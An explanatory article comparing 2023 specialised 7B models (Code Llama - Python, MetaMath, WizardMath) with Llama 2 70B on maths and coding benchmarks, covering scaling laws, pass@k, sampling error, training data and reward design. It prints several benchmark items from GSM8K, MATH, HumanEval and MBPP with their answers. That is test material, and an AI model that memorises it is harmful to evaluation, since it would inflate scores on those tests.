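# Specialised 7-billion-parameter language models that beat 70-billion-parameter general models at maths and coding

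## What is being compared: model size, training and test scores

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The computation consists of billions of multiplications and additions, and the adjustable numbers in it are the model's parameters. A "7B" model has about seven billion parameters and a "70B" model about seventy billion.

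In 2023 researchers trained general 7B models further on code or mathematics. The resulting models scored higher on standard tests than Llama 2 70B, a general model ten times the size. How surprising that is depends on how much size normally improves performance, what the extra training consisted of, and what the tests measure.

### Parameters and pretraining

A new model's parameters are random numbers. In pretraining, a computer runs trillions of tokens of ordinary text through the model and, after each batch, adjusts every parameter slightly to make the actual next tokens more probable. This reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text.

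Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, and running the finished model takes about two. A 70B model therefore needs ten times as much computation as a 7B model for every token it reads or writes. It also needs ten times the memory, which at the common two bytes per parameter is 140 gigabytes rather than 14. That requires several data-centre processors instead of one good graphics card.

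### Why a larger model should win

People built larger models because of scaling laws. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss falls as a power of model size, of the amount of training text and of computing power, provided the other two are not limiting it. With ample data, loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the parameters multiplies loss by about 0.95 and a tenfold increase multiplies it by about 0.84. The largest models behind that fit had only 1.5 billion parameters, but the field readily extrapolated it to 7B and 70B.

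A model's performance depends on how much text it was trained on as well as its size. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, a 70B model that beat the 280B model Gopher on the same computing budget by training on four times as much text. This work led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, but that ratio only minimises loss for a fixed training budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now deliberately train small models far past it because small models are cheap to run.

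Scaling laws compare models of different sizes trained on the same kind of text, so they give no reason why a small model trained on the right text should lose to a large one trained without it. Size still helps when specialists are compared only with each other. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tuned models of many sizes on Python and found that the loss followed a power law in model size, with an exponent of −0.13.

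Two forecasts from 2021 greatly overestimated how large a model would need to be to do well at maths. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, extrapolated from fine-tuned models of several sizes and estimated that solving 80% of their grade-school problems would take 10^16 parameters, more than a hundred thousand times as many as Llama 2 70B has. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, estimated that solving 40% of their competition problems would take 10^35 parameters. A 7B model described in the later version of *WizardMath* (2023) exceeded both scores. The forecasts varied model size but assumed the same training method, which later changed. Cobbe and colleagues also estimated that a 175B model would need at least a hundred times more training problems, a much smaller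 increase than their estimate for parameters.

### The Llama 2 family

Most of the 2023 comparisons involve Llama 2, a family of general models that Meta released in July 2023 with 7B, 13B and 70B parameters (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). Meta also trained a 34B version but did not release it. Meta trained every size on 2 trillion tokens from the same mix of public sources. That is about 29 tokens per parameter for the 70B model and 286 for the 7B, so the 7B model was already far beyond the Chinchilla rule. Pretraining took 184,320 processor-hours for the 7B model and 1,720,320 for the 70B.

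Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B were trained on the same data, so the gap between their scores is close to a direct measure of the effect of size. The other differences are small, such as a memory-saving change to the larger model's design. Anyone could also download the parameters. Llama 2 7B therefore became the base model, or pretrained starting point, for many specialists, and Llama 2 70B became the general model for them to beat.

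### Training after pretraining

Developers turn a base model into a specialist by several methods, often one after another.

Continued pretraining extends a model's original next-token training with a large body of text from one domain. In *Code Llama*, Rozière, Gehring and colleagues (2023) trained the smaller Llama 2 models on 500 billion more tokens, 85% of them code. For a Python version, they added another 100 billion tokens, mostly Python. The 7B Python model's total training computation, estimated as parameters times tokens, is still only about 13% of Llama 2 70B's.

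Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers to example questions. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the training data might be hundreds of thousands of worked solutions instead of billions of tokens of raw text.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model trains on answers it has generated. Something scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, the scorer can be a simple checker that compares a number or runs a program. Elsewhere it is usually a second model trained to predict a judgement. Meta made Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of Llama 2, by SFT followed by RL of this second type. The scoring models had learned from more than a million human comparisons between pairs of answers.

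In distillation, a stronger "teacher" model writes the training questions, the answers or both, and a smaller model trains on them. For *WizardMath*, OpenAI's GPT-4 rewrote existing problems into easier and harder ones and then wrote step-by-step solutions. When a distilled 7B model outscores a 70B model, the result may be partly due to a teacher stronger than both.

### Four tests

Two tests of mathematics and two of programming carried most of the 2023 claims.

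Cobbe and colleagues built GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, with about 7,500 for training and 1,319 for testing. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must find how many each person gets (4 × 24 = 96, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6). Problems take two to eight steps, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. A marking program checks only the final number, so faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer gets full credit.

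MATH is much harder. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, across seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. In one of the easier problems, Tom has a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones, and the model must find how many different groups of two he can choose. The answer is 7, made up of six pairs of different colours and one yellow pair. The model must put its answer in a marked box, and a program checks for an exact match after removing differences of format, such as 0.5 versus 1/2. On a sample of 20 problems, with an hour to work and no calculator, a student who disliked mathematics got 40%, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90%.

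HumanEval, by Chen and colleagues, has 164 Python problems. Each gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model writes the rest. In one of the simplest, the model must write a function that adds one to every element of a list, so that [1, 2, 3] becomes [2, 3, 4]. The code must pass every one of a set of hidden tests, which average 7.7 per problem. The problems are original because public code repositories, which these models train on, already contained solutions to many existing ones.

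The fourth test, MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), comes from *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021). It has 974 short tasks that crowdworkers wrote for entry-level programmers, 500 of them for testing. One task is to check whether a number is one less than twice its reverse, as 73 is (twice 37, minus one). The model is given three tests with each task, and its code must pass them. Some failures come from vague task descriptions. When the researchers clarified the wording, their model's score on 100 problems rose from 63% to 79%.

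The training sets affect what a score means. A maths specialist can be trained on thousands of official GSM8K and MATH problems, plus any number of variations on them, before it is tested on questions of the same type. This is a legitimate use of the training sets, whereas training on leaked test questions would not be. The general model has not been trained in the same way. For coding, MBPP offers only 374 problems for fine-tuning, and HumanEval offers none.

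### From answers to scores

A base model is trained to continue text, not specifically to answer questions. Testers therefore use few-shot prompting, in which they put a few solved examples before the new question and the model continues the pattern. This doesn't change the model's parameters. Touvron and colleagues used eight examples for GSM8K, four for MATH and three for MBPP. HumanEval needs no examples because each problem gives the model the start of a function to continue.

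For mathematics, the training examples usually show the working, and the model then writes out its own steps before the answer. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next one. Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6B model tuned on GSM8K solved 20.6% of the problems this way, but only 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer directly. But Hendrycks and colleagues reported in 2021 that their models did worse on MATH when the models wrote out a solution first.

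A model can also try more than once. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a single answer solves, and pass@k is the share that at least one of k answers solves. Chen and colleagues estimate it by generating n answers to each problem, counting the c correct ones, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the chance that k answers drawn at random are all wrong. Suppose 3 of 10 answers are correct. Then pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The tempting shortcut, 1 − 0.7^5, gives 0.83, which is too low because it treats the draws as if a wrong answer could come up twice.

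The choice of k can greatly affect a model's score. Rozière and colleagues measured Llama 2 70B on HumanEval at 30.5% for pass@1 and 87.0% for pass@100. The model could produce a working function for most of the problems, but usually not on the first attempt. Pass@100 also overstates how useful a model is in practice, since someone has to know which of the hundred answers works. Comparisons between specialist and general models mostly use pass@1, often with the model taking the most probable token at each step.

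These are the pass@1 scores that Touvron and colleagues reported for the two ends of the family:

| Test | Solved examples in prompt | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 | 14.6% | 56.8% |
| MATH | 4 | 2.5% | 13.5% |
| HumanEval | 0 | 12.8% | 29.9% |
| MBPP | 3 | 20.8% | 45.0% |

Llama 2 70B has ten times the parameters of Llama 2 7B and was trained on the same text, and its scores were between 2.2 times (on MBPP) and 5.4 times (on MATH) as high. A specialist built on the 7B model had to close that gap through further training. Small leads are somewhat unreliable, particularly on HumanEval, where one problem is worth 0.6 points and a score near 30% has a standard error of about 3.6 points. When Rozière and colleagues reran the Llama 2 models on the two programming tests, the scores differed from Meta's first figures by up to 3 points, though by no more than 0.6 for the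 7B and 70B models.

None of the four tests can rank the leading models of 2026. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026 and found GSM8K scores for only ten and HumanEval scores for four. They judge GSM8K, HumanEval and MBPP to be worn out. On MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, put the top models between 98.2% and 99.2%, too close to tell apart. The Llama 2 models scored far below this ceiling. On GSM8K, the 70B model scored 42 points higher than the 7B, a gap large enough to show whether a specialist had closed it.

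## The 2023 results: Code Llama and WizardMath against Llama 2 70B

Only some versions of Code Llama 7B and WizardMath 7B outscored Llama 2 70B, at programming and maths respectively, though people often summarise the 2023 results as if all of them did. Of the three 7B versions of Code Llama that Meta released, only the Python one beat Llama 2 70B on both programming tests. The first WizardMath 7B scored below Llama 2 70B on both maths tests.

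### Code Llama on Python

Meta released Code Llama in August 2023, a month after Llama 2. The plain version is for programming in general. Code Llama - Python had extra training on that one language, and Code Llama - Instruct had extra training on following requests. Rozière and colleagues measured their pass@1 scores alongside those of Llama 2:

| Model | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.2% | 20.8% |
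| Llama 2 70B | 30.5% | 45.4% |
| Code Llama 7B | 33.5% | 41.4% |
| Code Llama - Instruct 7B | 34.8% | 44.4% |
| Code Llama - Python 7B | 38.4% | 47.6% |

In their abstract, Rozière and colleagues name only the Python model as beating Llama 2 70B on both tests. Elsewhere they call the plain 7B model and Llama 2 70B "roughly equivalent" at Python.

The plain model lost to Llama 2 70B on MBPP partly because Meta trained it for two features that the test doesn't use. It was trained to fill gaps in the middle of a program, which is useful in code editors, and then to handle inputs of 16,384 tokens instead of 4,096. A 7B model with the same code training but neither feature scored 46.2% on MBPP, just above Llama 2 70B. Gap-filling training lowered the score to 44.6%, and long-input training lowered it further to 41.4%. HumanEval scores hardly changed (32.3% without the two features, 33.5% with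 both). The Python model had no gap-filling training, but long-input training lowered its score by 1.8 points on HumanEval and 2.6 on MBPP. Without the long-input training, it would have led Llama 2 70B by 9.7 points on HumanEval and 4.8 on MBPP.

The Python model also led when each model had ten attempts at a problem, by 70.3% to 59.4% on HumanEval and 70.3% to 66.2% on MBPP. With a hundred attempts, its lead on HumanEval was smaller, at 90.6% to 87.0%. On MBPP it scored 84.8% with a hundred attempts, but the paper gives Llama 2 70B's score as 83.1% in one table and 85.5% in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

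### Code Llama in other languages

Rozière and colleagues also tested the models on MultiPL-E, a translation of HumanEval into other programming languages, and concluded that even the plain 7B model outperforms Llama 2 70B on it. The 7B model's average score across six languages is higher than Llama 2 70B's. The last row below leaves out TypeScript.

| Language | Llama 2 70B | Code Llama 7B | Code Llama - Python 7B |
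|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 30.4% | 28.6% | 32.3% |
| Java | 31.7% | 34.2% | 35.4% |
| PHP | 34.2% | 24.2% | 32.3% |
| TypeScript | 15.1% | 33.3% | 23.9% |
| C# | 25.9% | 25.3% | 24.7% |
| Bash | 8.9% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Average of all six | 24.4% | 26.3% | 27.5% |
| Average without TypeScript | 26.2% | 24.9% | 28.2% |

Code Llama 7B averages 26.3 across the six languages, compared with 24.4 for Llama 2 70B, and each model wins three. Code Llama 7B's higher average comes entirely from TypeScript. Without that language, Llama 2 70B averages 26.2 and Code Llama 7B averages 24.9.

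The 70B model's 15.1% on TypeScript looks like an anomaly. Llama 2 34B scored 21.4% on the same problems, although the 70B model beat it in each of the other five languages by 5 to 14 points. Llama 2 70B would have matched Code Llama 7B's six-language average with 26.5% on TypeScript, which is less than it scored on C++, Java or PHP. The specialists' TypeScript scores are also erratic. Before long-input training, the 13B Python model scored 42.1% and the 34B Python model only 23.9%. The test set-up may be responsible, in which case the six-language average isn't a good basis for ranking Llama 2 70B against Code Llama 7B.

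The Python model leads Llama 2 70B both with TypeScript (27.5 to 24.4) and without it (28.2 to 26.2), even though its last 100 billion tokens of code training were mostly Python, which none of these six tests uses.

### WizardMath and MetaMath

A team from Microsoft and the Shenzhen Institute of Advanced Technology released the first WizardMath models in August 2023, in 7B, 13B and 70B sizes. In September, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) introduced a rival family in *MetaMath*, also built on Llama 2. On 19 December, the WizardMath team released a new 7B model, v1.1, built on Mistral 7B, a newer general model from the French company Mistral AI. A later revision of the *WizardMath* paper reports another 7B model, again built on Llama 2.

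| Model | Date | Base model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | | 56.8% | 13.5% |
| WizardMath 7B v1.0 | August 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 54.9% | 10.7% |
| MetaMath 7B | September 2023 | Llama 2 7B | 66.5% | 19.8% |
| WizardMath 7B v1.1 | December 2023 | Mistral 7B | 83.2% | 33.0% |
| WizardMath 7B, revised paper | September 2024 or later | Llama 2 7B | 84.1% | 43.5% |

The original version of *WizardMath*, from August 2023, claimed that its 13B model beat Llama 2 70B, with 63.9% on GSM8K and 14.0% on MATH. It did not claim this for the 7B model, which it compared only with models of up to about 40B. The mistake is easy to make because the current version reports 84.1% for a Llama 2 7B model under the same title and original date.

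MetaMath 7B is the earliest model in the table to beat Llama 2 70B on both maths tests, and it used the same 7B base as the first WizardMath. WizardMath v1.1, released in December, scored much higher, partly because it was built on a stronger base, Mistral 7B. In the tables that accompany *WizardMath* v1.1, untuned Mistral 7B scores 37.8% on GSM8K and untuned Llama 2 7B scores 12.3%. Mistral 7B also scored higher after both were tuned on MetaMath's training data, with 77.7% on GSM8K and 28.2% on MATH, compared with 66.5% and 19.8% for Llama 2 7B. WizardMath v1.1 also beat the 70B maths models that the two teams had released earlier in the year, WizardMath 70B (81.6% and 22.7%) and MetaMath 70B (82.3% and 26.6%).

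The 84.1% in the revised paper isn't a 2023 result, because the revision includes models built on Qwen2.5, which came out in September 2024. The score does show that Llama 2 7B, the weaker of the two bases, could also reach that level. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, had already reached 82.6% and 40.6% with the same base in March 2024.

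### How much of the gap could be chance

A test contains only a sample of the problems it might have contained, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard calculation. If a model solves a fraction p of n problems, the standard error of its score is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

Code Llama - Python 7B solved 63 of HumanEval's 164 problems, so its score has a standard error of √(0.384 × 0.616 / 164) = 0.038, or 3.8 percentage points. Llama 2 70B solved 50, with a standard error of 3.6 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the gap is √(3.8² + 3.6²) = 5.2 points. The gap is 7.9 points, or 1.5 standard errors, which is below the conventional threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Two equally good models would differ by at least this much, in either direction, about 13% of the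 time.

The same calculation for the other comparisons with Llama 2 70B gives:

| Model and test | Problems | Gap (points) | Standard error of gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama - Python 7B, HumanEval | 164 | +7.9 | 5.2 | +1.5 |
| Code Llama 7B, HumanEval | 164 | +3.0 | 5.1 | +0.6 |
| Code Llama - Python 7B, MBPP | 500 | +2.2 | 3.2 | +0.7 |
| Code Llama 7B, MBPP | 500 | −4.0 | 3.1 | −1.3 |
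| WizardMath 7B v1.0, GSM8K | 1,319 | −1.9 | 1.9 | −1.0 |
| WizardMath 7B v1.0, MATH | 5,000 | −2.8 | 0.7 | −4.3 |
| MetaMath 7B, GSM8K | 1,319 | +9.7 | 1.9 | +5.1 |
| MetaMath 7B, MATH | 5,000 | +6.3 | 0.7 | +8.5 |
| WizardMath 7B v1.1, GSM8K | 1,319 | +26.4 | 1.7 | +15 |

None of the four Code Llama results is statistically significant by this calculation, including the plain model's loss on MBPP. The first WizardMath 7B roughly tied with Llama 2 70B on GSM8K and clearly lost on MATH. MetaMath's wins are far too large to be due to a lucky choice of problems.

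The calculation is too pessimistic, though, because the scores aren't independent. Both models attempted the same problems, and models tend to fail on the same hard ones. A paired test takes advantage of this by looking at the difference between the two models on each problem. Miller gives its standard error as

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B),

where r is the correlation between the two models' results across the problems. For the HumanEval gap to reach 1.96 standard errors, r has to be at least 0.40.

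The Python model solved 13 more problems than Llama 2 70B, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many problems only one of the two models solved. If the Python model solved 28 that Llama 2 70B missed, and missed 15 that Llama 2 70B solved, the two disagreed on 43 problems and the lead is just significant. If the split was 44 against 31, which is about what we would expect if the two models' results were independent, the same lead is weaker evidence. Determining whether the lead is significant requires results for each problem, and the published tables give only totals.

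*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared a very large number of model pairs and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single score. A paired test would therefore probably lower the smallest significant gap on HumanEval from about 11 points to about 8 for models that solve about half the problems. Code Llama - Python's lead of 7.9 points is right at that threshold, at 2.1 times the 3.8-point standard error of its own score. Its MBPP lead rises to only about 1.0 standard errors, well short of significance. Wang also found that pairing and averaging over many answers to each problem could together make HumanEval gaps of 2 to 4 points detectable, but Rozière and colleagues used one answer per problem for pass@1.

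These formulas assume that scores follow a bell curve, which is less accurate for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) found that, in simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives 31% to 46% for the Python model on HumanEval and 24% to 38% for Llama 2 70B, so the correction changes little for scores in this range.

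The six other languages add less evidence than six independent tests would, because they use translations of the same HumanEval problems. A model that fails a problem in Java is likely to fail it in C# too. Miller measured this effect on MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems in ten languages, where allowing for the repetition raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The six languages contain roughly 960 problems in all, and even if each counted separately, the plain model's average lead of 1.9 points would be about one standard error.

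Other results do support a real lead for the Python model. On the MultiPL-E version of the Python problems, Rozière and colleagues got 40.4% for the Python model and 27.3% for Llama 2 70B. The gap of 13.1 points is about 2.5 standard errors even without pairing. These are nearly the same problems as before, so this isn't a second independent test, and the change in the gap shows how much the set-up can affect it. By December 2023 the group behind WizardMath had a much stronger 7B programming model, WizardCoder-Python. It scored 55.5% on HumanEval and 51.6% on MBPP, according to the tables released with *WizardMath* v1.1. It led Llama 2 70B by 4.7 standard errors on HumanEval and 2.0 on MBPP, so the HumanEval win was no longer borderline.

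### What the comparison leaves unequal

Sampling error reflects only the choice of problems. Test conditions also differed between the specialists and Llama 2 70B, and the programming comparison is fairer in this respect. The maths comparison has the larger gaps, but its test conditions were unequal in several ways.

The maths specialists had been tuned to answer questions, unlike Llama 2 70B. Ordinary tuning raises scores on these tests a lot. Yu and colleagues list a baseline in which Llama 2 7B goes from 14.6% to 41.6% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on the test's own training problems, with no rewriting or extra data. That gain is about half of the 52-point gap between Llama 2 7B and MetaMath 7B. Tuning helps the larger model too. With the same kind of synthetic maths data, Li and colleagues got 90.6% from Llama 2 70B and 82.6% from the 7B. Code Llama and its Python version are base models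 with more pretraining on code, so neither side of that comparison had been tuned to follow instructions.

The maths training data also came from the tests' own training sets. Yu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to turn the GSM8K training problems into 240,000 examples and the MATH training problems into another 155,000, roughly 32 and 21 examples per problem. Llama 2 70B had only the few solved problems in its prompt. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B only on the GSM8K-based examples, it scored 64.4% on GSM8K but 5.7% on MATH. Trained only on the MATH-based examples, it scored 17.7% on MATH and 34.6% on GSM8K. In both cases, it beat Llama 2 70B on the test its training examples came from and was far behind on the other. HumanEval has no training set, so Code Llama could not have had this advantage there.

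The prompts also differed. The WizardMath team gave its models no solved examples. It put each question in the instruction format used in training, followed by "Let's think step by step." On the *WizardMath* 7B model page, the team asks users to keep strictly to its prompts, but advises against the step-by-step wording for simple questions. Rozière and colleagues gave Code Llama and Llama 2 the same number of examples. In their own experiments, one 13B version of Code Llama - Instruct scored 46.2% on MBPP with three examples and 20.4% with none. Without examples, models of this kind sometimes failed to put their code in the requested format.

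Ordinary standard errors don't include this kind of variation. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Solomon Messing that the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. If the true errors are about twice the calculated ones, MetaMath's lead on GSM8K is still significant, at about 2.6 standard errors, but the evidence for Code Llama - Python's lead on HumanEval becomes weak, even with a paired test.

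Finally, the developers of the specialists did the testing. Meta tested both Code Llama and Llama 2 itself. The WizardMath team tested its own models but took most of the rival scores from the Llama 2 paper or from other developers' reports, and the MetaMath table repeats many of the same figures. Copying scores can hide large differences in method. Yu and colleagues list Code Llama 7B at 25.2% on GSM8K, while Rozière and colleagues, who built the model, measured 13.0%. The published GSM8K figures for Llama 2 70B agree much better, at 56.8% and 56.5% in Meta's two papers.

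## How the small specialists were trained

Code Llama 7B and the first WizardMath 7B both started from the parameters of Llama 2 7B. Meta trained Code Llama on hundreds of billions more tokens of public code. The WizardMath team trained its model on a far smaller set of maths problems, with solutions written by other language models, and then used reinforcement learning (RL). Many later specialists were trained with GRPO, a newer form of RL that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced with a 7B maths model in early 2024.

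### Code Llama: continued pretraining on code

Rozière and colleagues mixed some discussion of code and some ordinary text into both stages of Code Llama's continued pretraining. The last column shows how many times the model went through each body of text.

| Stage | Type of text | Share of tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, 500 billion tokens | Code | 85% | 2.03 |
| | Discussion of code | 8% | 1.39 |
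| | Ordinary text | 7% | 0.01 |
| Python, 100 billion tokens | Python | 75% | 3.69 |
| | Code in all languages | 10% | 0.05 |
| | Discussion of code | 10% | 0.35 |
| | Ordinary text | 5% | under 0.01 |

Dividing the number of tokens by the number of passes gives about 209 billion tokens of distinct code, about 20 billion of them Python. The first stage already included all of this Python, so the Python model saw each file nearly six times in total.

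The ordinary text was included to limit how much the model forgot. Its 7% share came to 35 billion tokens, and the collection it came from was so large that the model rarely saw the same document twice. Early experiments suggested that including it also raised scores on MBPP.

The code training changed Llama 2 substantially. Developers usually fine-tune with a lower learning rate (the size of each change to the parameters) than they used in pretraining, but Meta got the best results by keeping Llama 2's original rate for the 500-billion-token code stage. It lowered the rate only for later stages. At 4 million tokens per update, the code stage changed every parameter about 125,000 times.

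The plain 7B model also learned infilling, or filling gaps in existing code, which slightly lowered its MBPP score. A language model normally uses only the text before the point where it is writing, but a programmer's cursor usually has code on both sides. Meta therefore rearranged about 90% of the files that fitted whole into a training sequence. A program cut each of these files at two random points into a beginning, a middle and an end, moved the middle to the last position, and marked the joins with special tokens. The model then predicted the rearranged file token by token as usual, so it had processed both the beginning and the end by the time it reached the middle.

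The Python model was trained without infilling in a separate run through the same 500 billion tokens, so it is not a further-trained copy of the released Code Llama 7B.

Both models finished with a short stage on long inputs. Part of the cost of processing a text grows with the square of its length, so Meta used the 16,384-token sequences only in this last stage. It also changed how the model represents position. Llama 2 rotates pairs of numbers inside the model by an angle that grows with a token's position in the text. The pairs turn at different speeds:

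angle per token for pair i = θ^(−2i/d),

where d is the count of numbers being rotated and θ is a constant. Meta raised θ from 10,000 to 1,000,000. For the pair halfway down the list (i = d/4), the angle falls from 0.01 to 0.001 radians per token, so a full turn takes about 6,280 tokens instead of 628. Slower rotation reduces the model's bias towards nearby text. The resulting models remained stable on inputs of up to 100,000 tokens. The stage normally lasted 10,000 updates, or 20 billion tokens, but Meta stopped the plain 7B model after 3,000 because some of its configurations gave unstable test scores.

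Only Code Llama - Instruct trained on purpose-made exercises, alongside the conversation data Meta had collected for Llama 2-Chat. Llama 2 70B wrote 62,000 interview-style programming questions, and about 52,000 remained after Meta removed exact duplicates. For each one, Code Llama 7B wrote ten Python solutions and a set of unit tests, which are short checks that a piece of code gives the right output. Meta ran the tests and kept the first solution that passed. This produced about 14,000 exercises, with roughly three in four questions yielding nothing usable. Wrong solutions could still pass, because the same 7B model wrote both the solutions and the tests and could misinterpret a question the same way in both.

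Rozière and colleagues kept synthetic exercises out of the other two versions because they worried that the exercises might narrow the models to simple problems like those in HumanEval and MBPP. The Python model therefore beat Llama 2 70B without training on any synthetic exercises.

### How much computation, and how much code

The rule of six operations per parameter per token gives these totals:

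| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B pretraining | 7B | 2,000 billion | 8.4 × 10^22 |
| Code stage | 7B | 500 billion | 2.1 × 10^22 |
| Python stage | 7B | 100 billion | 0.4 × 10^22 |
| Long-input stage | 7B | 20 billion | 0.1 × 10^22 |
| **Code Llama - Python 7B, total** | 7B | 2,620 billion | **1.1 × 10^23** |
| **Llama 2 70B** | 70B | 2,000 billion | **8.4 × 10^23** |

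Specialising the model added about 31% to the cost of pretraining it. That is about 3% of what Llama 2 70B cost.

The rule is approximate, but it agrees with the processor-hours that Touvron and colleagues reported. Dividing the estimated operations by the reported time gives 127 trillion operations per second per processor for Llama 2 7B and 136 trillion for the 70B model. Both are a little over 40% of the rated maximum of the A100 processors Meta used, which is normal efficiency. All twelve Code Llama models, including 70B versions trained later, took 1.4 million processor-hours in total, less than Llama 2 70B alone.

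If only code is counted, Code Llama - Python 7B trained on more than seven times as many tokens as Llama 2 70B. Only 80 billion of Llama 2's 2 trillion training tokens, or 4%, were code. Code Llama - Python 7B had those 80 billion from its base model, another 425 billion from the code stage and 85 billion from the Python stage, for a total of 590 billion. Much of this is repetition. If each file is counted once, the total is at most about 290 billion, or 3.6 times Llama 2's 80 billion.

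Applying the same rule to the code tokens alone gives 2.5 × 10^22 operations for the 7B specialist and 3.4 × 10^22 for Llama 2 70B. The two models used similar amounts of computation on code, although Llama 2 70B used nearly eight times as much in total. This makes it less surprising that they score about the same on short programming problems. It isn't a full explanation, because models also learn skills from general text that help with programming, such as understanding the task.

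### WizardMath: problems and solutions from GPT-4

The revised WizardMath paper describes supervised fine-tuning on synthetic problems, followed by reinforcement learning. GPT-4 created the synthetic problems by rewriting the about 15,000 official training problems from GSM8K and MATH over five rounds. Two rounds made the problems easier and three made them harder, for example by adding conditions or requiring more steps. The team calls this method Evol-Instruct.

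The rewrites vary in quality. One original problem is to find the smallest positive integer whose cube ends in 888, and GPT-4's harder version also requires the number to be divisible by 3. The answer is 192 in both cases (192³ = 7,077,888), so a solver can ignore the new condition and still be right. Another original problem is to decide whether a function is even, odd or neither. In GPT-4's version, the solver has to introduce a variable y and compare the function with y², which doesn't affect the answer.

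The team filtered out close matches to test problems, which left 418,000 examples, about 28 for each original problem. GPT-4 wrote both the new problems and their solutions. Because the new problems have no official answers, the solutions are only as reliable as GPT-4.

SFT on this scale takes very little computation. Training a 7B model takes about 2.6 × 10^19 operations, assuming that examples average 500 tokens and the model goes through the set three times. That is roughly a thousandth of the computation Meta used to turn Llama 2 7B into the Python model. The estimate excludes the RL stage and all of GPT-4's own computation.

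### Scoring questions and steps

The WizardMath team trained two scoring models for the RL stage, again using GPT-4's judgements.

One of them scores questions. GPT-4 ranked five versions of each problem, the original and four rewrites, by clarity, completeness and difficulty. The scoring model then learned to give higher-ranked questions higher scores. Difficulty and clarity can conflict. In a sample ranking of six problems, GPT-4 put a clear question about how far a runner sprints in a week below a confused one about a person's yearly reading, which supposes that a leap year might have 13 months.

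The other model scores each step of a solution. The fine-tuned model solved problems, and GPT-4 marked every step as correct (1), unclear or unhelpful (0) or wrong (−1). The scoring model learned from these marks to rate new steps.

The reward for a solution combines the two scores:

r = r_q × r_a, with r_a = min(s_1, s_2, …, s_n),

where r_q is the question's score and s_1 to s_n are the scores of the solution's steps. Here is an example with invented numbers. A question scores 0.8, and the model writes two solutions to it. The steps of the first score 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.85, so r_a is 0.30 and the reward is 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24. The steps of the second score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.92, so the reward is 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68. Training makes the second solution more likely relative to the first. If the question had scored only 0.2, the rewards would have been 0.06 and 0.17. The gap between them would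 have shrunk from 0.44 to 0.11, so a bad question has less influence on the model.

Taking the lowest score means that good steps can't make up for a bad one. In one case from the paper, a model had to count all the animals on a farm and in a zoo. It worked out most of the numbers correctly but left the zoo's 20 sheep out of the final sum, so it answered 100 instead of 120. The first six steps scored between 0.92 and 0.97 and the last three between 0.06 and 0.11. The average, 0.66, would have been a fairly good reward for a wrong answer, but the minimum is 0.06. A model that scored only the whole solution gave it 0.89.

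### How PPO uses the reward

The team used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, to update the model based on rewards. A reward of 0.5 might be excellent on a hard problem and poor on an easy one, so PPO compares each reward with a prediction. A separate network, the value model, is trained to make this prediction from the text so far. The advantage, A, measures how much better the result was than predicted.

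For each token, let ρ be its probability under the model now, divided by its probability when the model wrote the solution. PPO adjusts the parameters to increase

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A),

where "clip" means that any value outside the two limits is replaced by the nearer limit. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive. Increasing ρ improves the result until the token is 1.2 times as likely as before, and beyond that there is nothing more to gain. With a negative advantage, the incentive stops once the token is 0.8 times as likely. This prevents a few unusually good or bad solutions from changing the model too much at once. PPO as usually applied to language models also has a penalty for drifting away from the model that RL started with.

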